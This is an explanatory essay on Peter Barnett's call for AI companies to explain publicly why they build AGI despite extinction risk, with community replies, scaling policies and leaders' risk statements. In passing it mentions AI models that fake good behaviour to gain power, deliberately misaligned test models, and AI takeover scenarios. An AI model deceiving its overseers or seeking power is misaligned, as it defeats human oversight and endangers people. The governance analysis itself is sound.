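# Should AI Companies State Publicly Why They Build AGI Despite the Risk of Extinction?

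## What Peter Barnett asked AI companies to say in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans", while Google (2025) sets a lower bar, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have warned in public that AI could cause human extinction, but their companies have kept building it. One question in AI governance is whether these companies owe the public an explanation, and whether an explanation would do any good.

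On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed.

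The statement was deliberately short. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as making severe risks easier to discuss and showing experts who worried about them how many others did too. A sentence that so many people can sign leaves out a lot, including how likely extinction is and what might cause it. The possible causes are quite different. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes human misuse of AI from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The statement specifies only the outcome. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans, which is narrower than "catastrophic risk", a phrase people use with different thresholds. The statement also doesn't explain why three of the people who signed it were trying to build AGI.

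Peter Barnett asked for that explanation in a short piece posted on 17 October 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. He had joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, in December 2022, and is now on its Technical Governance Team, according to MIRI's profile of him. The post drew a handful of replies and counterproposals, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* later ranked it 36th among the forum's 2023 posts.

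### The argument

In *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023), Barnett points out that three of the big AI companies, which he calls "labs", say misaligned AI could threaten humanity's existence. Their leaders also say they do not know how to build a safe and aligned AGI. Barnett argues that building it anyway looks like a bad idea, and even worse when the people doing so admit both things. Either the companies are being reckless, or something about their situation makes building AGI reasonable, in which case they should say what it is.

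Barnett does not name the three companies or quote them, but public statements by two of the likely candidates support his account. In July, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and admitted that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. This admission concerns superintelligence, a harder target than AGI, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it chose the harder target on purpose. In March, Anthropic had written in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Google DeepMind fits Barnett's account less well. Its published note from Hassabis to staff in April (Google DeepMind, 2023) mentions building more general AI "safely and responsibly" and the need to work faster, but contains no admission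 that anyone lacks a method of control.

The companies did have a plan of sorts, which Barnett rudely but fairly describes as punting the problem to a different AI. OpenAI intended to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to align superintelligence. It gave itself four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It would test its methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether they were caught. But a human-level AI researcher is already close to AGI on most definitions, so OpenAI would have to build and trust something near the dangerous system before it had the help it was counting on.

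### Four reasons for building anyway

Barnett grants that certain reasons would make the attempt "a more reasonable thing to do", and he lists four, which depend on quite different assumptions. He gives each one line, without defending it or listing what would have to be true for it to work.

A company may want to reach AGI first because it thinks a less careful developer would otherwise get there. This assumes that somebody will build AGI soon whatever the company does, and that the company would take more care than the likely winner. It also assumes that the first developer's care protects people from the second developer's system. If a careless rival finishes six months later with an equally dangerous system, winning has delayed that danger by six months, unless the winner can use the time to stop the rival or make the rival's system safer.

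The company may instead fear what Barnett calls multi-polar scenarios, where several AGIs, or several groups that each control one, compete with nobody in charge. Anyone who builds AGI for this reason must believe that one dominant project is safer than several, which is a large claim about concentrated power. They must also believe that their own entry makes a single dominant project more likely, even though a new entrant would seem to add a competitor. OpenAI's charter had a clause that addressed the same worry through cooperation, under which OpenAI would help other organisations advance safety late in the development of AGI instead of racing them.

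Rivalry with other nations, particularly China, is a reason to keep building AGI only if a foreign project is close enough to take the lead from a company that stops. The company must also think that its own progress doesn't speed up the rival, either by giving it published methods or by alarming it. It is also unclear whether the company is trying to prevent extinction or dictatorship. In the same document, OpenAI worried about an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, which is a serious concern. A company could accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction to avoid a dictatorship, and the public would presumably like to know if it is doing so.

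The reason Anthropic had argued for at most length is that alignment research needs large models. Anthropic held that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how safety methods change as models grow. It added that if large models are very dangerous, proving it would probably require large models. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-minded research may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Barnett's wording adds the condition that "some other factor" must mean bigger models are coming soon. Without such a factor the reason is circular, because people need to learn how to align bigger models only if someone is going to build them.

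OpenAI had published its reasons five months before Barnett wrote, and they only partly overlap with his. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argues that the technology will lead to a much better world, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because costs fall every year, the number of developers is growing, and a halt would take something like global surveillance. The first reason supports building AGI at some point, but gives little support for building it before anyone can control it. The second supports the assumption that others will build AGI anyway, but not the further claim that OpenAI's participation makes extinction less likely. OpenAI also named nothing that would lead it to stop.

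### The model statement

Barnett drafted a one-paragraph example of the statement he wanted companies to make to the public and policymakers. It has four parts.

In the statement Barnett proposed, the company first admits that it is attempting to build AGI, "which is very dangerous and could cause human extinction". Many executives had signed something similar as individuals. Once the company itself says this, outsiders can check whether it is consistent with what the company tells investors, customers and legislators.

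The draft then gives the reason for building AGI anyway, but only as "the specific situation we are in". With that phrase alone, a company would have to explain very little, so Barnett adds in a footnote that companies must actually specify the situation that forces them to build AGI. A company that does this makes a factual claim that other people can question. If it says that a less careful developer is close behind, they can ask which developer, how close, and less careful by what measure.

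The company then makes the counterfactual claim that by building AGI it "reduces the chance of human extinction", compared with not building it. This is the strongest claim in the statement and the easiest to fudge, because a company can describe its excellent safety work at length without making the comparison. An outsider who has the claim in writing can ask for the company's two estimates of extinction risk, one if it builds AGI and one if it doesn't.

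The draft ends with a stopping condition. The company would "strongly consider stopping" if it noticed "specific, verifiable observations about the world", which each company fills in for itself. A useful condition would match the company's reason for building AGI. To invent two examples, a company that builds because of a careless rival might name the rival's acceptance of outside inspections, and a company that builds in order to study large models might name evidence that the same lessons can be learned from small ones. Outsiders could then watch for the event and see what the company did. In the draft, the company also promises more firmly that it would stop trying to build AGI if it were not in its specific situation. The softer wording applies only to the observations, and it leaves the company to judge whether they mean that its situation has changed.

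The draft also has the company say that it wishes it did not have to do this. Nobody can check whether that wish is sincere, and the statement would lose little without it. Another, more important footnote extends the demand to companies that scale AI systems "to levels that are not known to be safe", so a company cannot avoid the demand by not using the term AGI.

The companies had partly explained when they would stop. Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and a near-pessimistic one that might require halting AI progress while safety research caught up. It said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of these scenarios, and warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. This is a condition for stopping, but it is too vague for an outsider to tell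 whether it has been met. OpenAI said that public standards for when to stop a training run were important, but did not propose one.

Barnett says in his opening paragraph that trying to build AGI is "a very bad idea", but his demand for an explanation does not depend on that view. Someone who thinks Anthropic is right to build frontier models can also want it to publish its reasons and the conditions under which they would no longer apply. They might want this more than Barnett does, because they expect the reasons to withstand scrutiny. Publishing the reasons would not earn a company Barnett's agreement. The only consequence he gives for staying silent is that companies "should not be surprised" if others think they are reckless.

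### The counterfactual claim in numbers

An invented example shows what the counterfactual claim involves. Suppose that if a company stays out, other developers build AGI with a 20% risk of extinction. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of getting there first, and its own AGI would carry a 10% risk. Otherwise somebody else wins and the risk stays at 20%. The total risk if the company joins is then

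0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 20% = 3% + 14% = 17%.

Joining has cut the risk by 3 percentage points, and the claim is true. The reduction equals the company's chance of winning multiplied by how much safer its AGI would be than its rivals', so it is small if either number is small. With a 10% chance of winning, the company would reduce the risk by one point. If its AGI were no safer than anyone else's, it would not reduce the risk at all, even if its intentions were good.

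The calculation also assumes that the other developers carry on as before, but one more serious competitor could make everybody hurry. If the haste adds more than 3 percentage points to the total risk, the claim fails, even if the company is still twice as safe as its rivals. If only the rivals become more careless, a rise in their risk from 20% to a little over 24% would be enough to cancel the whole benefit.

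*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a theoretical case for expecting such an effect. It models a race in which each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The risk of disaster equals the amount of safety the winner gives up. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If the teams also regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and skill counts for no more than risk-taking, the formula gives a 50% risk of disaster with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Adding a team usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real companies. The model also gives every team the same preferences, so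 it cannot represent an unusually careful entrant, which is what a company making the counterfactual claim says it is. It therefore addresses the harm that joining the race might do, but the company would still have to show the benefit.

Outsiders cannot measure these probabilities directly, but they can question the assumptions behind them, such as how far ahead the company is, what precautions it takes that its rivals do not, and whether its past releases made them move faster.

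Listeners cannot tell from a p(doom) alone whether a leader believes their company has raised or lowered the risk. The term is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, often with no event or period specified, and several company leaders have given one. Suppose the head of the invented company gives a p(doom) of 17%. In the example, joining lowered the risk from 20% to 17%, but the figure would be the same if joining had raised it from 12%. Listeners also would not know whether the 17% refers to extinction, or what would persuade the company to stop.

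## Replies and counterproposals, 2023 to 2025

Several people who replied to Barnett on LessWrong agreed that companies should explain themselves, but disagreed about how much to ask for, how badly candour would hurt the first company to try it, and whether OpenAI had already done enough.

### A smaller request

One commenter supported the proposal but wanted companies to begin with an easier step, a web page stating how large their leaders think the risks are. In the commenter's example, which used made-up figures, a company's leaders put the risk of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%, and the risk of an AI from their own company doing so within five years at around 3%. They gave separate figures for an AI system taking over a large part of the world mostly by itself (10%) and for AI helping terrorists kill more than a billion people (3%). Whenever the company wrote about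 preventing a "catastrophe", it would name the event it meant and link to the page. It would define "AI safety" in the same way.

Such a page would fix most of the problems with a bare p(doom), because readers would know which event each figure refers to and sometimes over what period. It would need another line for extinction, since a billion deaths would leave most people alive. The bigger omission is the counterfactual claim, because a company can estimate the harm its own AI might do without having any view on whether the world would be safer if it closed. The invented company that cut the total risk from 20% to 17% contributed 3 of those 17 points itself. Its own share would still be 3 points if its entry had made its rivals reckless and raised the total to 25%.

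The commenter would have accepted a very optimistic page. If a company put the risk at one in ten thousand, its critics would at least know where they disagreed and could argue the point. But a company can easily publish a low number, and nobody can check it. Still, a low number in writing would be awkward for a company whose chief executive gives a high one in interviews, and the company would have to explain any change to the figure.

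### The cost of going first

A company that publicly admits the risk might lose business to competitors that don't. Suppose OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill a billion people, while Meta kept dismissing such warnings as fearmongering. One commenter guessed that OpenAI would lose a great many customers, because no firm wants to be seen buying from a supplier that says it might end the world when a competitor sells something similar without such a warning. In the worst case, regulators would crack down on OpenAI and treat Meta far more lightly.

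Another commenter doubted that the effect was so strong. The commenter said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance that his technology could end civilisation at around 25%, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had been as dismissive as the objection assumes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seemed to have suffered much. The commenter also asked for an example of a company that had called for regulation of its industry and ended up more tightly regulated than its competitors, but nobody in the thread gave one.

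This is only weak evidence, because few corporate buyers hear about a remark in an interview, and in October 2023 there was hardly any regulation of advanced AI that could have affected the candid companies. The same commenter wondered whether a paragraph in an obscure part of a company's website could matter much more than its chief executive saying the same thing in public. If it doesn't, companies whose leaders already talk this way would risk little by publishing, and the objection mostly disappears. A paragraph that did matter more would do the company some harm, but the public would also have a better reason to want it.

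The second possibility seems closer to the truth. A chief executive's opinion doesn't commit anyone else at the company and may not outlast their tenure, whereas outsiders can compare a statement on the company's website with what its lobbyists tell legislators. Companies also seem to treat executives' opinions and company statements differently. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025), part of an index of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, reported that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews but its corporate communications rarely mentioned them.

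The commenter who proposed the web page also suggested that companies publish at the same time, so that nobody has to go first, but saw a possible antitrust problem. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, and those limits might extend to an agreement about what to tell customers. To avoid such an agreement, a nonprofit or a regulator could put the same questions to every company and publish the answers on one day, much as an outside nonprofit wrote the extinction statement of May 2023 and collected the signatures. But Meta's leaders did not sign that statement, and a voluntary scheme would probably leave out the company it most needed, because a dismissive competitor is what puts the first company to publish at a disadvantage.

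A further comment was that regulators might respond to companies' stated plans and motives with rules that let a company build an early AGI but not use it for safety research. This would be close to the worst outcome for a company that said it was building AGI to get help with alignment.

### Had OpenAI and Anthropic already explained themselves?

In another reply, a commenter quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, and asked whether Barnett would be happy if other companies wrote something similar. They conceded that OpenAI had not discussed what would make it stop.

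OpenAI admitted that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". It justified building AGI anyway by arguing that the benefits are so great that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable. That argument is too easy, because Barnett had not asked anyone to stop forever. OpenAI's argument about timing was better. Many of its staff thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected coordination to be easier on a short timeline and worried about a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that would let AI leap ahead once somebody learned how to use it.

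The timing argument comes closest in the document to a counterfactual claim, but it is only about when AGI arrives, not whether OpenAI should be the one to build it. A company that relied on this argument would also have a reason to oppose a rapid build-up of chips, and outsiders could check whether it did.

OpenAI wrote only one thing about stopping, which was that it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. One reader, in the discussion of *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, took this to mean that OpenAI was ready to halt its continuous deployment if things went badly. The reader may have been right, but a company can stop releasing models while it goes on building more powerful ones. OpenAI also did not say what would show that the balance had shifted.

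Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published less than two weeks later, comes closer to what Barnett wanted. It includes an admission, a reason and, loosely, a stopping condition. Anthropic accepted that work like its own might speed up dangerous technology, but it left readers to infer the counterfactual claim that its safety research outweighs this effect, and by how much.

The commenter who quoted OpenAI also raised a more fundamental objection, that AI companies may not actually wish they didn't have to build AGI. If so, the sentence about wishing in Barnett's model statement would be false coming from them. A company that builds AGI mainly for its benefits also could not honestly promise to stop if its careless rivals disappeared, because it would not stop. It would have to write a different statement, admitting that it accepts some risk of extinction for those benefits and saying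 how large that risk is. The public would learn at least as much from that as from Barnett's version, so the objection is to his wording and does not weaken the case for disclosure.

Company leaders' private beliefs are hard to establish. One commenter cited a talk in which Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, said he had spoken to the heads of all these companies and heard roughly what Barnett wanted them to say. This account is second-hand, and the commenter agreed that the public should not have to rely on Leahy for this information.

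### Private motives and the case for waiting

A different commenter wanted companies to separate their altruistic motives from their selfish ones. Building AGI because humanity needs it for further technological progress is a contestable reason, but one that people can debate. Building it now because life-extending technology might otherwise arrive too late for the chief executive would be selfish. The commenter also asked companies that claim the risk is worth taking to provide their estimates, with the data and methods behind them.

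The request for estimates is more useful than the request for motives. Outsiders cannot check motives, and a chief executive who wants to be rich or to live forever may still run the safest company in the field. Selfish motives matter mainly because they might lead a company to keep building after its public reason no longer applies, and a verifiable stopping condition guards against that better than admitting to those motives would.

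Someone replied that the enormous benefits of AGI don't justify building it now, because they will still be available in 20 years, when people will have had more time to learn how to build it safely. The first commenter largely agreed, saying that the benefits could outweigh a major risk of extinction only if the future were discounted very steeply. The commenter still thought society should at least consider the argument from benefits, but would not say the same of anyone's private wish for immortality.

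Both were a little quick, because people whom AGI might have saved would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, so a 20-year delay would span some 1.2 billion deaths, equal to 15% of the 8 billion people alive. If AGI built today would prevent all of them, which is a very generous assumption, and only present lives count, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 15 percentage points. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold falls to 1.5 points, and counting future generations lowers it much further. A company that builds now for the benefits is relying on some view about these quantities. It could publish that view, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not do so in their 2023 documents.

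Barnett's one line on rivalry with China also needed more explanation. One commenter thought the Chinese government was less likely than some other possible developers to kill everyone by accident, but more likely to build a superintelligence that kept the Communist Party in power permanently. On that view, the reason to beat China is to prevent dictatorship more than extinction.

### Scaling policies as a partial substitute

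Companies had meanwhile begun to publish policies that overlap with Barnett's stopping condition. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies how capable an AI system a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, published the paper three weeks before Barnett's post. Anthropic had adopted such a policy by October.

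A company can write a thorough scaling policy without saying why it is building AGI. Under such a policy, the company may stop when its own models reach certain capabilities, but it continues once it has better protections. Barnett wanted stopping conditions tied to the company's reason for building AGI at all. If a company is building AGI because a rival is careless, and that rival drops out, its scaling policy gives it no reason to reconsider.

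The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if the company could not put protections in place quickly enough. But he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, and METR, which also supported these policies, expected voluntary commitments to fall short.

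Twelve days after Barnett's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed the missing explanation in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023). Habryka said he would much prefer frank interviews in which somebody asked Anthropic's leaders why they were building AGI if they thought it had a decent chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt liked that idea but also wanted a written policy, partly so that employees could point to it when they objected to something or blew the whistle.

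Habryka also distinguished between a company describing what it expects to do in various circumstances and binding itself to do it. A company that cannot take its words back will commit to very little and keep its real thinking out of the document. Habryka thought this was why Anthropic's policy had left the most crucial decisions for later. Barnett's draft combines a candid account of the company's reasoning with a promise to stop in one paragraph, and the promise may well make the account less candid. Greenblatt replied that a company could label some passages as current policy and others as its best guess. He also thought it mostly a good thing for companies to face consequences for backing out of a safety commitment. Labelling the passages seems workable, and Barnett's softer phrase, "strongly consider stopping", already does this in part.

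Habryka's alternative was "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would say when they would stop scaling or stop trying to develop AGI, and when they would resume, so that others could criticise the conditions. He acknowledged that a company under enormous commercial pressure may find a way to pass whatever test it has agreed to without becoming any safer. He also feared that an incomplete policy would reduce critics' pressure on Anthropic and that the missing parts would never be added. This is a real argument against accepting half measures, including the web page of probabilities.

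Greenblatt, who had argued the more hopeful side of the dialogue, later reviewed it and described himself as somewhat more cynical. He thought AI companies probably would not pause unilaterally, and he did not expect them to commit to tests that are hard to cheat. One option he now found more promising was for a third party to examine a company's internal evidence and tell the public how large the risk is and whether the company is withholding anything important. The public would then no longer depend on the company's description of itself.

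Barnett's post was also reassessed in the LessWrong review that ended in February 2025. In a note labelled "perfunctory", one reviewer held that a responsible developer should not pause on its own, but should talk about "the crazy situation it's in", the costs and benefits of its options, what it would do in different worlds, and its views on the risks. The reviewer added that no company had done this, and that *Core views* did not qualify. The reviewer did not argue for this harsh verdict on the company that had written the most, but the missing comparison is a good reason to accept it. The reviewer also asked for less than Barnett had. A company can say what it would do in different worlds without binding itself to do it, which avoids Habryka's problem.

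### Asking employees to speak instead

One proposal was for employees to make such statements if their companies would not. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, published on 19 September 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau addressed people who join AI companies to make them safer, believe the race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or human disempowerment, and would prefer a ban. They wanted these employees to say so publicly. They said those with influence should press their company to promise not to retaliate, and should tell the public if it refused. They wanted everyone else to praise the employees who speak out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet. Their main argument was that governments and rival companies will find it hard to agree on a halt if nobody knows how many insiders would welcome one.

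A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined in the comments. The researcher thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce their own influence inside the company. The researcher regretted that people might draw wrong conclusions from a recent podcast appearance, and thought listeners should always assume that anyone representing a large company in the media is not fully speaking their mind. If that is right, the public can learn little about risk from a calm interview with a company's safety staff.

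The researcher's main opponent in the thread had heard that elected officials notice when companies warn of danger but never ask to be stopped along with everyone else. The opponent guessed that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The researcher, also guessing, would have been shocked to see more than 50 people sign up, out of thousands. Some insiders did become much blunter within a year. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Anthropic researchers warned publicly that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. But warning of a danger is easier than asking for a ban on your employer's main project.

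Other commenters objected to the social pressure. If a community rewards people for one opinion, some will claim to hold it when they don't, and the statements will then reveal less about what insiders think. Bagiński and Buteau replied that they had never meant to make anyone support something they didn't believe.

Some employees answered. One who works on capabilities at OpenAI took the risk from superintelligence seriously but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. This person felt good about speeding up the technology and opposed a pause partly because it would deprive people of the benefits. The reply supports the earlier objection to Barnett's wording, since this employee does not wish that OpenAI could stop.

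An Anthropic employee came much closer to the model statement, giving an admission, a reason, a counterfactual claim and a stopping condition in a few sentences. The employee called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. The employee nevertheless worked on capabilities, believing that more influence for Anthropic was probably good on balance, and counted the resulting acceleration as a downside. The employee would probably quit if many people at other companies felt the same way and would act on it.

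## What company leaders were on record as saying by the end of 2025

Company leaders' remarks about extinction in these years were scattered across interviews, essays and testimony. Several people collected them, for different purposes and with different biases.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worried that future AI would cause an existential catastrophe, ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked what AI companies were doing about safety. It went live on 30 April 2024, according to LessWrong's *Frontier AI Companies* page. Stein-Perlman listed things companies could do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or preparing for models that fake good behaviour to gain power, and scored seven companies on each using public information. The highest score any company got was 70% for safety research, 8% for preparing for deceptive models and 5% for security against the most capable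 hackers. He stood by the text more than the numbers, and called the scores and weights largely judgment calls.

The site also had resource pages that did not feed into the scorecard, including one that listed companies' commitments. Stein-Perlman announced that page in May 2024 in *AI companies' commitments*, where he argued, much as Habryka had, that companies should sometimes explain their plans for various situations and keep those explanations separate from binding promises. When a safety measure would be costly and useless for a company to take alone, he wanted the company to promise to take it if the others did, and to say what assurance it would need from them.

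Another resource page covered what companies wanted from governments. It replaced Stein-Perlman's earlier collection, *AI labs' statements on governance*, which covered three companies. He believed that by August 2023 the collection had all their relevant announcements and blog posts, though probably not every speech or interview, and he favoured quotations about safety over those about other goals of regulation. The quotations are policy positions, and a company can support licensing without saying how likely it thinks extinction is. In September 2025 he wrote that every American company at the frontier opposed strong regulation to some degree, according to a summary of his newsletter on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page.

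Stein-Perlman also questioned the companies directly. In *Questions for labs* (2024), he reported that he had sent several of them questions a week earlier and received almost nothing back, apart from a very limited answer from one person speaking in a personal capacity. Companies can easily ignore one man with a website, but this is still a bad sign for a nonprofit that wants to put the same questions to every company, unless it can pressure them to answer. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

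### Other collections and their biases

AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a wiki page last edited in March 2024, quotes company leaders and academics, including both sceptics and people worried about AI risk. AI Impacts, a research group, labels the page an early draft that may contain errors, and expects "strong selection bias" in both the people and the words it quotes. The page wrongly lists Altman and Amodei as signatories of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training very large models. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* contradicts this, and Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the frame of the letter was wrong.

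The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled the views of Big Tech executives because he thought the press had underreported them. He often reproduces whole exchanges with interviewers, and he asks readers to send in what he missed. His latest entries date from December 2024. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has a longer and more recent page of dated quotations, each one or two sentences long, but doesn't say how it chose them.

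Lovely and ControlAI both quote Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, from December 2023, but they chose different remarks. ControlAI quotes his warning that even specialised AI could be very bad for humanity because of its use in weapons, while Lovely quotes him saying that he is "very optimistic" and thinks AI is much more likely to save people than destroy them. Both quotations are presumably accurate, but someone who read only one of the pages would misunderstand his view.

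The Future of Life Institute recorded companies' statements more systematically in the extreme-risk indicator of its index of AI companies. The November 2025 version covers eight companies, three of them Chinese, and separates official communications from leaders' remarks, the distinction that matters most for Barnett's proposal. The institute also campaigns, and it gives credit for signing its own open letters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a new edition of the whole index published in July, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a B- and a D+, and Google DeepMind a B- and a D. The information-sharing grade combines ten indicators, so a company can do well on it without explaining why it is building AGI.

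All these collections can show that someone said something on a certain date, but they are much weaker evidence of how often that person says it or what they tell investors at other times.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Altman has the longest record. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added that other threats were more certain to happen but were unlikely to kill everyone. A few months later he joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Lovely dates the joke to June and ControlAI dates it to July. The Future of Life Institute's version includes a softening "sort of" that is missing from the other two versions.

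In January 2023 Sam Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". ControlAI's quotation stops there, but AI Impacts includes his next sentence, which says he is more worried about accidental misuse in the short term. He was more guarded before the Senate in May. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then spoke vaguely of "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

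His public tone then became more optimistic. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." According to Lovely, the only risk he named in a September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI was disruption to employment. In 2025 he wrote that living through the transition would feel "impressive but manageable". He had also asked senators in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Yet in October 2025 he answered "Yes" when an interviewer asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence.

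Lovely thinks Altman began playing down extinction as OpenAI got closer to profit and he got closer to power. The timing fits, but Altman gave a different account in December 2024. He said he expected AGI to arrive soon and matter much less than people thought, with many of the safety concerns coming later, during a long transition from AGI to superintelligence. This would reconcile most of his remarks, including the one-word answer. If he believes it, a statement from OpenAI about the dangers of building AGI would be mild, and Barnett would have to ask about superintelligence to get a more informative answer.

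OpenAI's official language also became milder and much vaguer. In July 2023, the company wrote of "human extinction". In the November 2025 post that the Future of Life Institute quotes, it said it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic".

### The other companies

The institute judged Anthropic to be the only one of the eight companies whose leaders and official communications both raise extreme risks regularly and without prompting. But extreme risks need not mean extinction. Amodei told Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and said that Anthropic worries mostly about threats to "the lives of millions of people". He too changed his emphasis for a while. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how good the future could be, partly to shed his reputation as a doomer, and the next month he declined to give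 an interviewer a p(doom). He said people should measure risks as they arise, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down."

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to this optimistic tone. It argues that if Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 to 25%, and Anthropic feels forced to proceed because others are, then the company "should be begging world leaders" to end the race. The criticism is fair, though limited. A company that builds AGI only because its rivals do has strong reason to want them stopped, and its lobbying is better evidence of whether it wants that than its essays are.

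Google's leaders differ. Hassabis has called it "insane" to say there is nothing to worry about, and has compared AI to nuclear energy. The collections contain no probability from him. Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Four months later he said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic because humanity would unite against the danger if p(doom) were high. People can unite against a danger only if somebody tells them about it, and Google's official communications rarely mention extreme risks. The institute credits Google DeepMind with updating its safety framework twice in 2025 to cover more extreme risks, including rogue AI.

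Meta's leaders mostly reject the premise that AGI poses a serious risk of extinction. In 2024, LeCun called worries about existential risk "complete B.S.", while Mark Zuckerberg more cautiously said that nothing the field was working on over the next year came close to posing such a risk. ControlAI lists Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as warning in March 2025 that the worst foreseeable outcome of a state project to build superintelligence is "omnicide", the killing of everyone. Wang was still running Scale AI then, so the remark is weak evidence of Meta's position. Under Barnett's proposal, a company whose leaders see no serious risk of extinction would have nothing to admit.

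Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and now runs xAI. According to the institute, xAI's official communications contain nothing about extreme risks. In late 2025, Musk said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans".

Microsoft is missing from the institute's indicator, but both Lovely and ControlAI quote its executives, whose statements differ too much to make the company's position clear. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem", and in June that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, said in April 2024 that people should not invent such systems until they can prove them safe, and in November 2025 that systems able to improve themselves endlessly "must be avoided at all costs".

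The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, does not discuss extreme risks in its official communications. But in October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Silence from other Chinese companies is hard to interpret, because the institute cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government told one of them, DeepSeek, not to talk to the media without approval.

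### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Some leaders have given numbers, and journalists like to set them side by side. The exact wording shows how little they have in common.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Event described | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | ControlAI |
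| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given | Lovely |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Musk, February 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" | None given | ControlAI |
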